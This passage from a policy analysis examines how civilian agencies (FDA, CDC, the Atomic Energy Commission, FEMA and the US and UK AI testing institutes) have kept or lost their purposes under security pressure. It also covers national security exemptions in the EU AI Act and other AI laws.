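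The statute therefore cannot explain the different outcome in October. The damage to the FDA's reputation may have made its leaders more careful. Pew Research Center polling found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely take a Covid vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September. This fall also gave the White House a reason to compromise, because a vaccine that people refused would do little for the economy or the president.

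The FDA's senior scientists were also prepared to object publicly. Marks told Reuters in August that he would resign if the government approved an ineffective or unsafe vaccine. In September eight senior career officials promised in a newspaper article to defend the agency's scientific independence. Their threats were credible because the government could not easily replace people who understood vaccine trials.

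The companies helped too, although regulated firms often press for lighter rules. Nine vaccine makers pledged in September to seek authorisation only after showing safety and efficacy in a large trial. They had known about the two-month condition since the summer, so they could plan for it. They also had a lot to lose if the public thought politicians had rushed their product. Their support was partly luck, since a company close to finishing its trial before the election might have preferred a looser rule.

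Publishing the guidance on 6 October may have settled the matter. Until then, the White House could delay it without openly rejecting it. Afterwards, anyone could compare a company's evidence with the FDA's condition, and an early authorisation would have looked like a political favour. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* describes the posting as a way around the White House. The FDA did this through an existing, routine procedure.

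The White House kept pressing the FDA to authorise Pfizer's vaccine. Press reports said that on 11 December, White House chief of staff Mark Meadows told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to do so that day or resign. Hahn recalled an unfinished remark that might have been about his job. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening, but it had decided to do so the night before, so the threat could hardly have affected more than the timing.

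Hahn later argued that the FDA should be independent of HHS, because HHS could reverse the FDA's scientific decisions. Independence would probably help, but the events of August and October suggest that an AI regulator would also need staff willing to object publicly and a habit of publishing its criteria before it needs to use them.

### The CDC and the hospital data

In July 2020 HHS told hospitals to stop sending their daily Covid figures, such as the number of patients and free beds, to the CDC's reporting network. From 15 July they had to report to a new HHS database, either through their state or through a private contractor, TeleTracking. The change took effect within days of the order. Hospitals had to learn a new system during a surge in cases, and some of the CDC's public figures briefly disappeared.

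HHS wanted complete figures every day so that it could distribute scarce drugs, and it reasonably complained that the CDC's system was too slow. The new data were patchy at first but improved greatly, partly because the government made reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. Many public health experts feared that political appointees would control the numbers. CDC staff kept access to the data, and the agency's director, Robert Redfield, publicly supported the change. In December 2022 the government moved hospital reporting back to the CDC.

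The CDC's parent department, not the military, took this work from it, with the help of private contractors. The CDC also came under pressure over its advice. KFF Health News' *Trump White House Interfered With CDC Covid Reports, House Panel Finds* summarises testimony from CDC officials that bullying and job threats led to changes in public health guidance.

The FDA and the CDC both belonged to HHS and had long scientific reputations, but they differed in how easily HHS could bypass them. No company could sell a Covid vaccine without the FDA's consent, whereas HHS could redirect hospital data away from the CDC by sending hospitals a notice. The CDC's slow computers also gave its critics a practical argument against it. An AI evaluation body that only collects reports from companies would be in a similar position to the CDC, especially if its computers were slow too.

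### Handing the work back

The agreement between the two departments was originally due to expire on 31 January 2021, but they extended it twice, finally to 31 December. The Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed. From October 2021, military officials trained their HHS counterparts for about a month, then assisted while the HHS officials led. The partnership ended on schedule, and a new HHS office took over.

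HHS was not fully ready to take over the work. The programme's officials had divided it into nine areas, and GAO found that HHS had staffing gaps in four of them and no strategy for filling them. On 1 December HHS had not yet taken over any of the work on supply, production and distribution, and was still waiting for contractors. Defense Department staff were due to stay on in that area, and the Defense Department agreed to help with purchasing until at least September 2023. HHS disputed GAO's criticism and said it had completed the transfer.

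The end date made the return easier because the departments would have had to justify another extension. Officers also had careers to go back to, and vaccine logistics is far from what Halperin would have called the military's essence. An intelligence agency that had spent two years testing advanced AI models might be much less willing to stop. But HHS regained responsibility much faster than it built the ability to carry it out. A government that wants its civilian AI regulator to take work back from the NSA would need to start hiring well before the handover.

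### Whether weaker civilian agencies meant a bigger military role

If governments call in the military because civilian agencies lack capacity, we would expect countries with weaker health systems to have relied more on their armed forces during the pandemic. Most countries used their armed forces in some way, so researchers have compared what the forces did.

*How governance shaped military responses to the COVID-19 pandemic* uses original data to sort early military deployments into seven types, including logistics, enforcement and intelligence operations. It finds that state capacity influenced deployments, even after accounting for differences in how people viewed the military. Electoral considerations also mattered. Countries with elected leaders were significantly more likely to use the military to protect their borders, which is hard to explain by a shortage of medical staff or vehicles.

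*Military responses to COVID-19, emerging trends in global civil-military engagements* distinguishes between minimal technical support, mixed civilian and military work, and military-led responses, as in Indonesia and the Philippines. It links these differences to the strength of a country's civilian health system, its military history and its approach to public health. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from cases rather than a statistical test. Countries with weak health systems often have politically powerful armies as well, so it is hard to tell which of the two led to a larger military role. France also used a military field hospital, despite its strong health system.

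A larger project, described by the German research institute GIGA, collected monthly data on 34 countries in Asia and Latin America for 2020 and 2021. All 34 governments used their armed forces, mostly for health services, logistics and producing supplies. The researchers also surveyed experts about the effects on democracy. The main finding, according to *Military Involvement in COVID-19 Responses*, was that relying heavily on the military did not necessarily give it more political power or weaken democracy. Harm occurred only where the armed forces had already been pivotal before 2020, in weak democracies or militarised dictatorships.

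These studies modestly support the idea that capacity matters, but they do not isolate the effect of the responsible civilian agency's strength. To do that, researchers would need to compare countries with similar outbreaks and armies but different health agencies. The finding about existing military power is more directly relevant to AI. In the United States, the NSA is already central to cybersecurity, so borrowing its staff to test AI models may be riskier than borrowing Army purchasing staff was in 2020.

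### Deciding and carrying out

The authority to decide what the government will do is different from the capacity to carry it out, which consists of staff, contracts and equipment. In Operation Warp Speed, the military provided a great deal of capacity, but no general could declare a vaccine safe. An AI regulator might likewise borrow computers or security staff and still make its own decisions.

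Administrative work and policy are not always easy to separate. The Army's contracts settled how much the public paid and which rights companies kept, and those are policy choices even if officials regard them as paperwork. The FDA was less exposed to Army influence because it did not depend on the Army for evidence. Companies ran the trials and sent their data to the FDA, whose own scientists could analyse them. By contrast, NIST had relied on the NSA to tell it whether a standard was sound. If the NSA runs the only serious tests of a dangerous AI model, it will know the results first and can decide how to present them, even if the law gives another body the final decision.

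The FDA's success is only partial evidence that a civilian regulator would keep control. The military never wanted the FDA's job, and the people who pressed the agency were civilian politicians. Nobody thought that waiting two more weeks for safety data would help a hostile country. The case does show that a regulator with competent staff can resist a president's closest aides on a matter they care about, even in an emergency.

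| | Buying and supplying vaccines | Authorising vaccines | Collecting hospital data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The two departments and the programme's leaders | The FDA, under power delegated by the health secretary | HHS |
| Who carried it out | Mainly Army contracting staff, HHS teams and companies | FDA reviewers | Hospitals, states and contractors |
| Who saw the information | The departments and their contractors, with the public seeing some contracts later | The FDA and the companies, with much of it public before the decision | HHS, its contractors and the CDC, with some public figures |
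| Who could contest it | Congress, usually after the event | The companies, outside advisers and the public | Hospitals and experts, who could not stop the change |

Even the FDA's decisions were hard to challenge in court, because the law left emergency authorisations to the government's discretion. Most of the scrutiny came before the agency decided. On 10 December 2020 its outside advisers debated Pfizer's evidence in a meeting that anyone could watch online. They recommended the vaccine by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention.

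## How civilian agencies acquire security missions

The last premise of the argument for a civilian regulator is that the regulator keeps its civilian purpose. An agency can lose its purpose while keeping its offices, staff and legal powers. The FDA was doing the same job after the pandemic emergency as before it, but the surveillance court came out of its own crisis with a different job.

### Four kinds of gradual change

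Political scientists long explained institutional change mainly as the result of wars, revolutions and other shocks. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued that a series of small changes can transform an institution just as thoroughly. Mahoney and Thelen distinguished four kinds of gradual change in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010).

In displacement, new rules replace the old ones, either at once or as people gradually abandon the old system. Layering adds new rules, tasks or bodies to an institution without removing the old ones. A city might offer vouchers for private schools while keeping its neighbourhood schools, which could then slowly lose pupils and money. In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances change. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by not redrawing electoral districts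 as people moved to the cities. Conversion gives an existing institution a new purpose while largely keeping its legal form. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission and became a general community organisation.

Conversion can also make a civilian body stronger. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a deliberately weak commission to address workplace discrimination. Its staff and civil rights groups brought cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world.

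According to Mahoney and Thelen, the kind of change depends largely on how easily defenders of the existing arrangement can block changes and how much discretion officials have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can easily block changes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot easily block changes** | Displacement | Conversion |

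Strong defenders of an institution can usually save its old rules, but they often cannot stop others from adding new ones. They are also poorly placed to stop drift, which happens when nobody updates the rules. If the defenders are weak, reformers can replace precise rules outright. If the rules are vague, reformers don't need to replace them, because they can use the existing institution for another purpose.

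An AI regulator with a detailed statute and loyal supporters in Congress would therefore probably acquire security tasks on top of its existing ones. If a minister had instead set up the regulator on their own authority, with a vague duty to make AI safe, the next minister could give it a new purpose in a speech. But the table doesn't predict what that purpose would be, and it is much easier to tell in hindsight than in advance that a veto is weak or a mandate vague.

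### The civilian commission that built the bombs

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission in charge of atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the military's case. In a compromise, Congress put five civilians in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 but added a Military Liaison Committee. The committee had a right to information about military uses, and the service secretaries could take its objections to the president.

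The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear program from the Army on 1 January 1947, with about 4,000 government workers and 38,000 contractors' employees. Its legal mandate was to improve public welfare, subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Weapons dominated its early work, and the American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 1,169 in 1953. Civilian nuclear power was still experimental in December 1951, when a reactor in Idaho lit four bulbs.

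Civilian control affected who held the nuclear bombs. In 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked President Truman to give the armed forces custody of them, and Truman refused. But in April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred the nuclear cores of nine bombs to the Air Force, and President Eisenhower moved much of the stockpile into military custody later in the decade.

It also gave some civilians a chance to object to new weapons. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners opposed it by three votes to two. The commission could make its case to Truman, as the surveillance court could not in 2001, but the decision was his, and in January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead. He also had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year. Very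 few people knew enough to question him. When the commissioners gave Truman a written report on the stockpile in April 1947, they left the numbers blank and told him them aloud.

Congress revised the act in 1954 to let private companies own and run reactors under licences from the commission. This was layering, because the commission began promoting and regulating an industry while it continued to make weapons. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 framework as a model for AI because it combined commercial development with a single federal regulator. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the commission's abolition in 1974, which happened partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

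Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a military job from the start; the military did not gradually capture it. In 1946, advocates of civilian control won the fight over who would run the agency but had much less influence over what it would mostly produce. Advocates of a civilian AI regulator could make the same mistake if they concentrate on who appoints its head and neglect its duties.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

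The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has changed purpose more than once. President Carter created it in 1979 by combining offices for disaster relief and civil defence. Under President Reagan, it worked extensively on secret plans for keeping the government running after a nuclear war. Its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 nearly led to its abolition. James Lee Witt, who became director the following year, used mostly existing powers to cut back the nuclear planning and refocus the agency on floods, storms and earthquakes.

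After 9/11, Congress moved FEMA and all or part of 21 other agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security, effective 1 March 2003. FEMA kept its name and its responsibility for disaster relief, but its director no longer reported directly to the president. The homeland security secretary could also move many functions within the department after giving Congress 60 days' notice. In the table's terms, FEMA's defenders had a weak veto, and "preparedness" was vague enough to mean almost anything.

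FEMA lost influence over preparedness first. The department put the main grants for state and local emergency services in a separate office that had come from the Justice Department and specialised in terrorism. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for these services went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Of the 15 scenarios that the government used for planning, 12 were terrorist attacks and one was a major hurricane.

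FEMA was also short of people and money. *A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, found that 15 to 20 per cent of the agency's posts had been vacant. Many experienced managers had left. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, complained that the department had taken tens of millions of dollars from his operating budget for shared costs. It is hard to tell from FEMA's total budget whether he was right, because payments after big disasters make it vary greatly from year to year. But the agency struggled to pay for fairly small things. In July 2004 it ran an exercise in which a fictional hurricane flooded New Orleans, then postponed some of the follow-up planning for lack of funds.

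Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. FEMA was slow to send supplies and buses, and its managers often did not know what was happening. The agency's move into the Department of Homeland Security was only one reason. The city's levees failed, the state and city governments made serious mistakes, and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little disaster experience before joining the agency. FEMA was already part of the department in 2004, when it coped tolerably well with four hurricanes in Florida.

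The Coast Guard shows that an agency can take on a security mission without giving up its older work. It joined the Department of Homeland Security on the same day as FEMA and also took on a great deal of counterterrorism work, yet it rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Hurricane Katrina. The Homeland Security Act required that the Coast Guard remain a distinct entity and keep its ability to carry out its other missions. FEMA had no comparable protection. The law doesn't fully explain the Coast Guard's success, since it is also a military service with its own ships, helicopters and habits of command.

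The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 kept FEMA inside the department but gave it much the same protection. It returned most preparedness work to the agency, barred the secretary from moving its main functions elsewhere, and made its head the president's principal adviser on emergencies. It also required anyone appointed to the post to have experience managing emergencies and at least five years of executive leadership. Even these precise rules left a gap, which allowed the Trump administration to put David Richardson, who had no background in managing natural disasters, in charge temporarily in May 2025 without nominating him for the permanent post.

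### The American institute under three names

Neither the American nor the British AI testing institute has the kind of protection Congress gave the Coast Guard. The executive in each country created its institute without a statute and gave it a broad mandate. This puts both institutes in the same part of the table as FEMA in 2003, where we expect conversion.

The American institute began in November 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists its first tasks as developing standards for testing models, finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and giving researchers places to study new risks and "known impacts". The institute was also meant to work with universities, companies and civil society. According to the department, within a year it had a consortium of about 280 members and had tested a new model before the model's release.

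The institute took on security work before the change of president. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The members included the Defense Department, the NSA, ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, they would jointly assess risks in areas ranging from biological weapons to conventional military capabilities. This was a clear case of layering, because the civilian institute chaired the taskforce while keeping its other duties.

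The June 2025 change went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He then gave the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation duties that were largely about national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and coordinate with the intelligence agencies. Authenticating AI-generated content and working with civil society were no longer on the list. But the centre was also to be industry's main contact in government and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That made it a commercial advocate as well as a security tester, and a regulator could hardly do both credibly.

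MacKenzie, however, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". This is partly right, since the centre stayed in NIST, kept signing voluntary agreements with developers and still tested models for dangerous abilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

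The same announcement covered the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the centre's changed instructions. In his list, Lutnick had told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government could take part. Moving some tests onto classified systems may be sensible, for instance when they involve details of weapons, but it means fewer people can check the results.

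The centre's third name reveals almost nothing about its work. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered government departments in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre became CAISSI, and NIST now describes its functions in nearly the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In June, before the order, the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. The official lists of duties do not show this reported change.

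The centre's customers have changed more visibly than its staff. The original institute was meant to serve researchers and the public as well as developers. The centre now does much of its work for other parts of government, though not all of these are security agencies. For example, it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal offices, evaluate AI systems. ABC News reported staff departures and the lack of a permanent director, but these suggest weakness more than a takeover by intelligence officers.

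### The British institute's change of name

The British institute had security connections from the beginning. The government taskforce that preceded it had an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. But when the institute opened in November 2023, its stated aim was to explore "all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek.

On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government also announced a criminal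 misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Other partners would include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Ministers presented these changes as continuity. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but his department at least partly contradicted him by saying it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start", as Fortune (2025) reported. That fairly describes much of its testing but not its original remit. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses.

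The AI Security Institute's later work supports neither side fully. It kept studying the risk that AI systems might escape human control, which has no obvious military customer. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, had £27 million from the institute and its partners. Some work on social effects also survived, since the institute announced a partnership that month on the security and societal implications of AI voices. But its director at the end of 2025, Adam Beaumont, had come from GCHQ, and the institute says in its research agenda that it cannot publish all its methods and aims because the work is too sensitive.

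The American and British institutes had similarly weak legal protection, but the British one kept more of its earlier work and seems to have continued to publish more freely. The table doesn't explain this difference. Funding may be part of the reason, because a larger institute can add a team on criminal misuse without closing another. The two governments' attitudes probably mattered too.

### Whether a security mission keeps an agency alive

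A small civilian body may need a security mission to survive. Politicians who dislike regulation will often pay for protection against foreign enemies, and the money can support other work. Weapons justified the Atomic Energy Commission's enormous budget, for example, but the commission also supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals and paid for particle accelerators and basic research in biology. If it had been a purely scientific agency, it would almost certainly have had much less to spend.

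The security mission seems to have helped the American institute survive before it helped with funding. The centre's funding stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), so new security work had to compete with everything else for the same money. By the summer Congress was taking an interest, and the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thought it would eventually need nearly $100 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, was willing to support that sum, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more resources.

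A body that mainly studied bias would probably not have such broad support. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 2026) shows what kind of agency the support might produce. It would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation to run classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. The center's director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The draft would also let the center hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules.

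The centre would have no power to regulate, however. No federal, state or local government could use the information a company gave the centre to regulate the company's related activities. The director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, but could not release a company's information without its consent. The law would expire after five years. The law would give the centre a firmer legal position and a voice in a crisis, but the centre would still be an evaluation body. A later Congress that wanted a regulator would have to remove these restrictions first.

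A statute protects whatever purpose Congress writes into it, so advocates who want to save a civilian institute by putting it into law should worry about the wording as much as the budget. If the law mentions only national security and economic competition, the institute's lawyers may object when a future director wants to test whether chatbots harm teenagers.

### Telling adaptation from conversion

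An agency that takes on security work may simply be adapting. AI models that can hack into banks endanger the public, and a civilian regulator that ignored them would be failing at its job. The change becomes a conversion when the agency gives up its earlier purpose or lets its new partners decide how it serves that purpose.

The share of staff who do security work can be a misleading guide to whether an agency has undergone layering or conversion. Suppose 80 of an agency's 100 employees test products for the public. If the agency hires another 100 people for security work, the public-facing share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, but this is layering, because the same 80 people still do the same tests. If it hires nobody and moves 40 of the 80 to security work, the share also falls to 40 per cent, but the public gets half the testing it had before, which looks much more like conversion. To distinguish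 the two, one would need to check whether the agency still completes as many tests, reports and inspections as it used to.

Another sign is who receives an agency's findings, and when. The agency can share them with the NSA and remain civilian if the affected companies and the public also get what they need to protect themselves. If intelligence officers see everything first and decide what others may know, they have gained a good deal of control without any change in the law.

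Disagreements are the best evidence of which purpose an agency puts first, because it doesn't have to choose when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose a test shows that a model can exploit a flaw in hospital software. The hospitals want a warning, but an intelligence agency wants to keep the flaw secret so that it can use it abroad. A civilian agency might agree to delay the warning briefly, but if it regularly stays silent, it is putting the intelligence agency's interests first. NIST failed in a similar conflict in 2006, when it accepted the NSA's unexplained numbers for a cryptographic standard despite outsiders' doubts. Its mandate and most of its work had not changed.

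By these measures, the American institute has moved some way towards conversion, mainly because it dropped parts of its original work and outsiders can see fewer of its results. But NIST reports that CAISI is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, so outsiders can still criticise the centre's methods before it settles them, even when they cannot see its findings.

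## National security exemptions in civilian AI laws

Most civilian AI laws contain a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity from the law's scope. A civilian regulator can therefore have no power over some of the most dangerous uses of AI. These exemptions rarely matter while a model is an ordinary commercial product, but in a crisis they may determine whether the regulator can act.

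### What the EU's AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security unaffected and excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU kept this wording when it amended the Act in July 2026, and *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the current text. The exclusion applies to any type of body, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

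Much of the exemption's scope depends on the word "exclusively". *Recital 24* of the Act, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, explains the term (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add examples, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Suppose a company sells a system that recognises faces in live video to stadiums, police forces and an intelligence service. Because the company doesn't sell the system only for national security, it has to make the product comply with the Act. A police force may scan faces in a public square only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and normally needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The intelligence service can use the same system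 in the same square without meeting any of the Act's conditions, as long as it does so for national security. If it later lends the system to the police, the Act applies to their use of it, and they must make sure the system complies.

A product with civilian customers therefore stays within the Act, even though some of its uses fall outside it. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to build a separate version just to avoid the rules. That is probably right for a small maker of camera software, but a leading AI developer with a large defence contract could more easily afford a second version.

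The exclusion causes a different problem when a military system enters civilian life. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes critics who think checks at that point come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the system's makers collected data and trained it. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems must already meet procurement and certification standards. But a system can meet an army's reliability standards and still treat civilians unfairly. The EU also has no single body with authority to follow AI systems after their European Defence Fund projects end.

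The exclusion may not cover general-purpose models, which can power many different AI systems. Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, and the Act has separate rules for these models. Other exclusions in Article 2 mention "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters could have included both here. On this reading, a developer that sells a powerful model in Europe must still assess its risks and report serious incidents, even if European armies are among its customers. A government could argue that Article 2(3)'s opening sentence protects its national security powers in general, and no court has settled the point.

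The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion could matter as much as the military one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worried about models that companies use only internally, and developers have an interest in calling such use research.

### How far the Court of Justice might narrow it

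The exclusion's wording is partly a reaction to two judgments from October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that made telecoms companies give security agencies data about people's communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

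The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU privacy law applies when a government makes a private company process data, even for national security (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). Governments could not order companies to store everyone's data as a routine precaution. They could order it for a limited time if they faced a serious threat that was "genuine and present or foreseeable" and if a court or an independent body could review the order and make a binding decision.

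The Court held that these rules do not apply when national authorities intercept communications themselves, without requiring companies to help. The AI Act's exclusion ignores this distinction between private and purely governmental activity. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2024) describes how member states led by France, unhappy with the Court's approach, insisted on the exclusion during fierce negotiations.

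According to Vogiatzoglou, the exclusion arguably conflicts with the 2020 judgments, which she regards as part of the EU's primary law and therefore superior to the Act. But the French and Belgian judgment contains a good argument for the governments. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained there that an older data protection directive had excluded state security work regardless of who carried it out. In 2006 the Court had accepted that airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government for counterterrorism fell outside that directive. It reached a different result in 2020 because the newer law's exclusion was worded more narrowly. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", which is much closer to the old directive's wording.

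Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou give three reasons why such wording may not be enough. General data protection law still applies to companies' handling of personal data. The Court decides for itself what counts as an activity of the state. Its judgments also rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ordinary legislation cannot override.

The Court seems more likely to read the exclusion narrowly than to strike it down. It could read "exclusively" literally, or find that a government has defined national security too broadly. It could also apply data protection law to the companies involved. That would help people whose faces are in a police database, but it would do much less about a model like Mythos, which an intelligence service could use to attack a foreign power grid while processing hardly any Europeans' personal data.

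The Court's definition of national security covers preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, including terrorism. Public security, which is subject to EU law, has a very similar definition. The Court distinguishes the two partly by whether there is a serious threat, present or foreseeable, that goes beyond the permanent risk of disorder. A sudden AI crisis would meet this test much more easily than a slow increase in cybercrime, so governments would have their strongest legal case for the exemption when control over a model mattered most.

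### Treaties, South Korea and two American states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not require countries to apply its rules to activities protecting their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" because it applies to companies as well as governments. A country may still choose to apply the treaty to its security agencies. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, as does the Council of Europe's founding statute.

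Vogiatzoglou finds the AI treaty's security exemption hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such exclusion. Uses of AI that the treaty exempts are still subject to human rights law, so people can bring a case after an intelligence service has used AI against them. But a court judgment years later is a poor substitute for a regulator that can inspect the system beforehand.

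South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree. On a literal reading, this is narrower than the European exclusion. A commercial model that the Korean army buys was not developed only for defence, so the law should still apply to it. But the executive writes the decree and could define the excluded category broadly.

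California's SB 53 of 2025 makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. It has no general exclusion for models that the military uses. Instead, it has several smaller exceptions:

- Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.
- Developers may remove details from published documents to protect national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as the security concern allows.
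- The law gives way to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

The last exception could be the most important in a crisis. If a federal contract forbids a developer to disclose anything about a failure on a military network, the developer could argue that it need not report that failure to California. It would still have to report to the state about its commercial products, so the exception removes a particular duty rather than exempting the whole model.

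New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and like that law, it has no general exclusion for military or intelligence models. It does exempt academic research by accredited universities. Even without such an exclusion, neither state could use its law to control how the NSA uses a model, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government's operations.

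### American national security systems

The United States has no general federal law on civilian AI, but a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for the government's own use of AI. Before an agency uses AI for something with serious consequences for people, such as deciding who gets benefits, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. These rules do not cover AI that is part of a "national security system".

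Congress defined "national security system" in a 2014 law on information security. The term covers systems used for intelligence, for codes and codebreaking, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine administration such as payroll. Any system that officials must protect at all times under the rules for classified information also counts, even if it is used for payroll.

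Officials can thus change which rules apply to a model by installing a copy on a classified network. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. A benefits office using the same models would still have to follow M-25-21.

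Presidents have written separate rules for national security AI systems. In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* compares the framework to the EU's approach. The framework prohibited a short list of uses, including some involving decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and allowed a longer list of "high-impact" uses with extra oversight and risk assessments before deployment. The memorandum also made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the government's main contact for voluntary tests of private developers' models.

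President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026, a week before the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also rescinded the "associated guidance". It directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. That policy was to be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules, but only "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due within the same 90 days.

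NSPM-11 bars unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls these assurances "lip service". The administration argued that Biden's memorandum had slowed adoption and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Either way, the episode shows that internal rules are fragile. Biden's successor replaced his memorandum after 19 months, with no vote in Congress, and NSPM-11, like most such memoranda, gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

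The new memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially change one without the government's approval. The military has a good reason for this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during a battle. But if a civilian regulator discovered a dangerous flaw in a model and ordered the developer to withdraw it, the developer could switch off its commercial service while the military's copy could keep running until the military agreed to stop.

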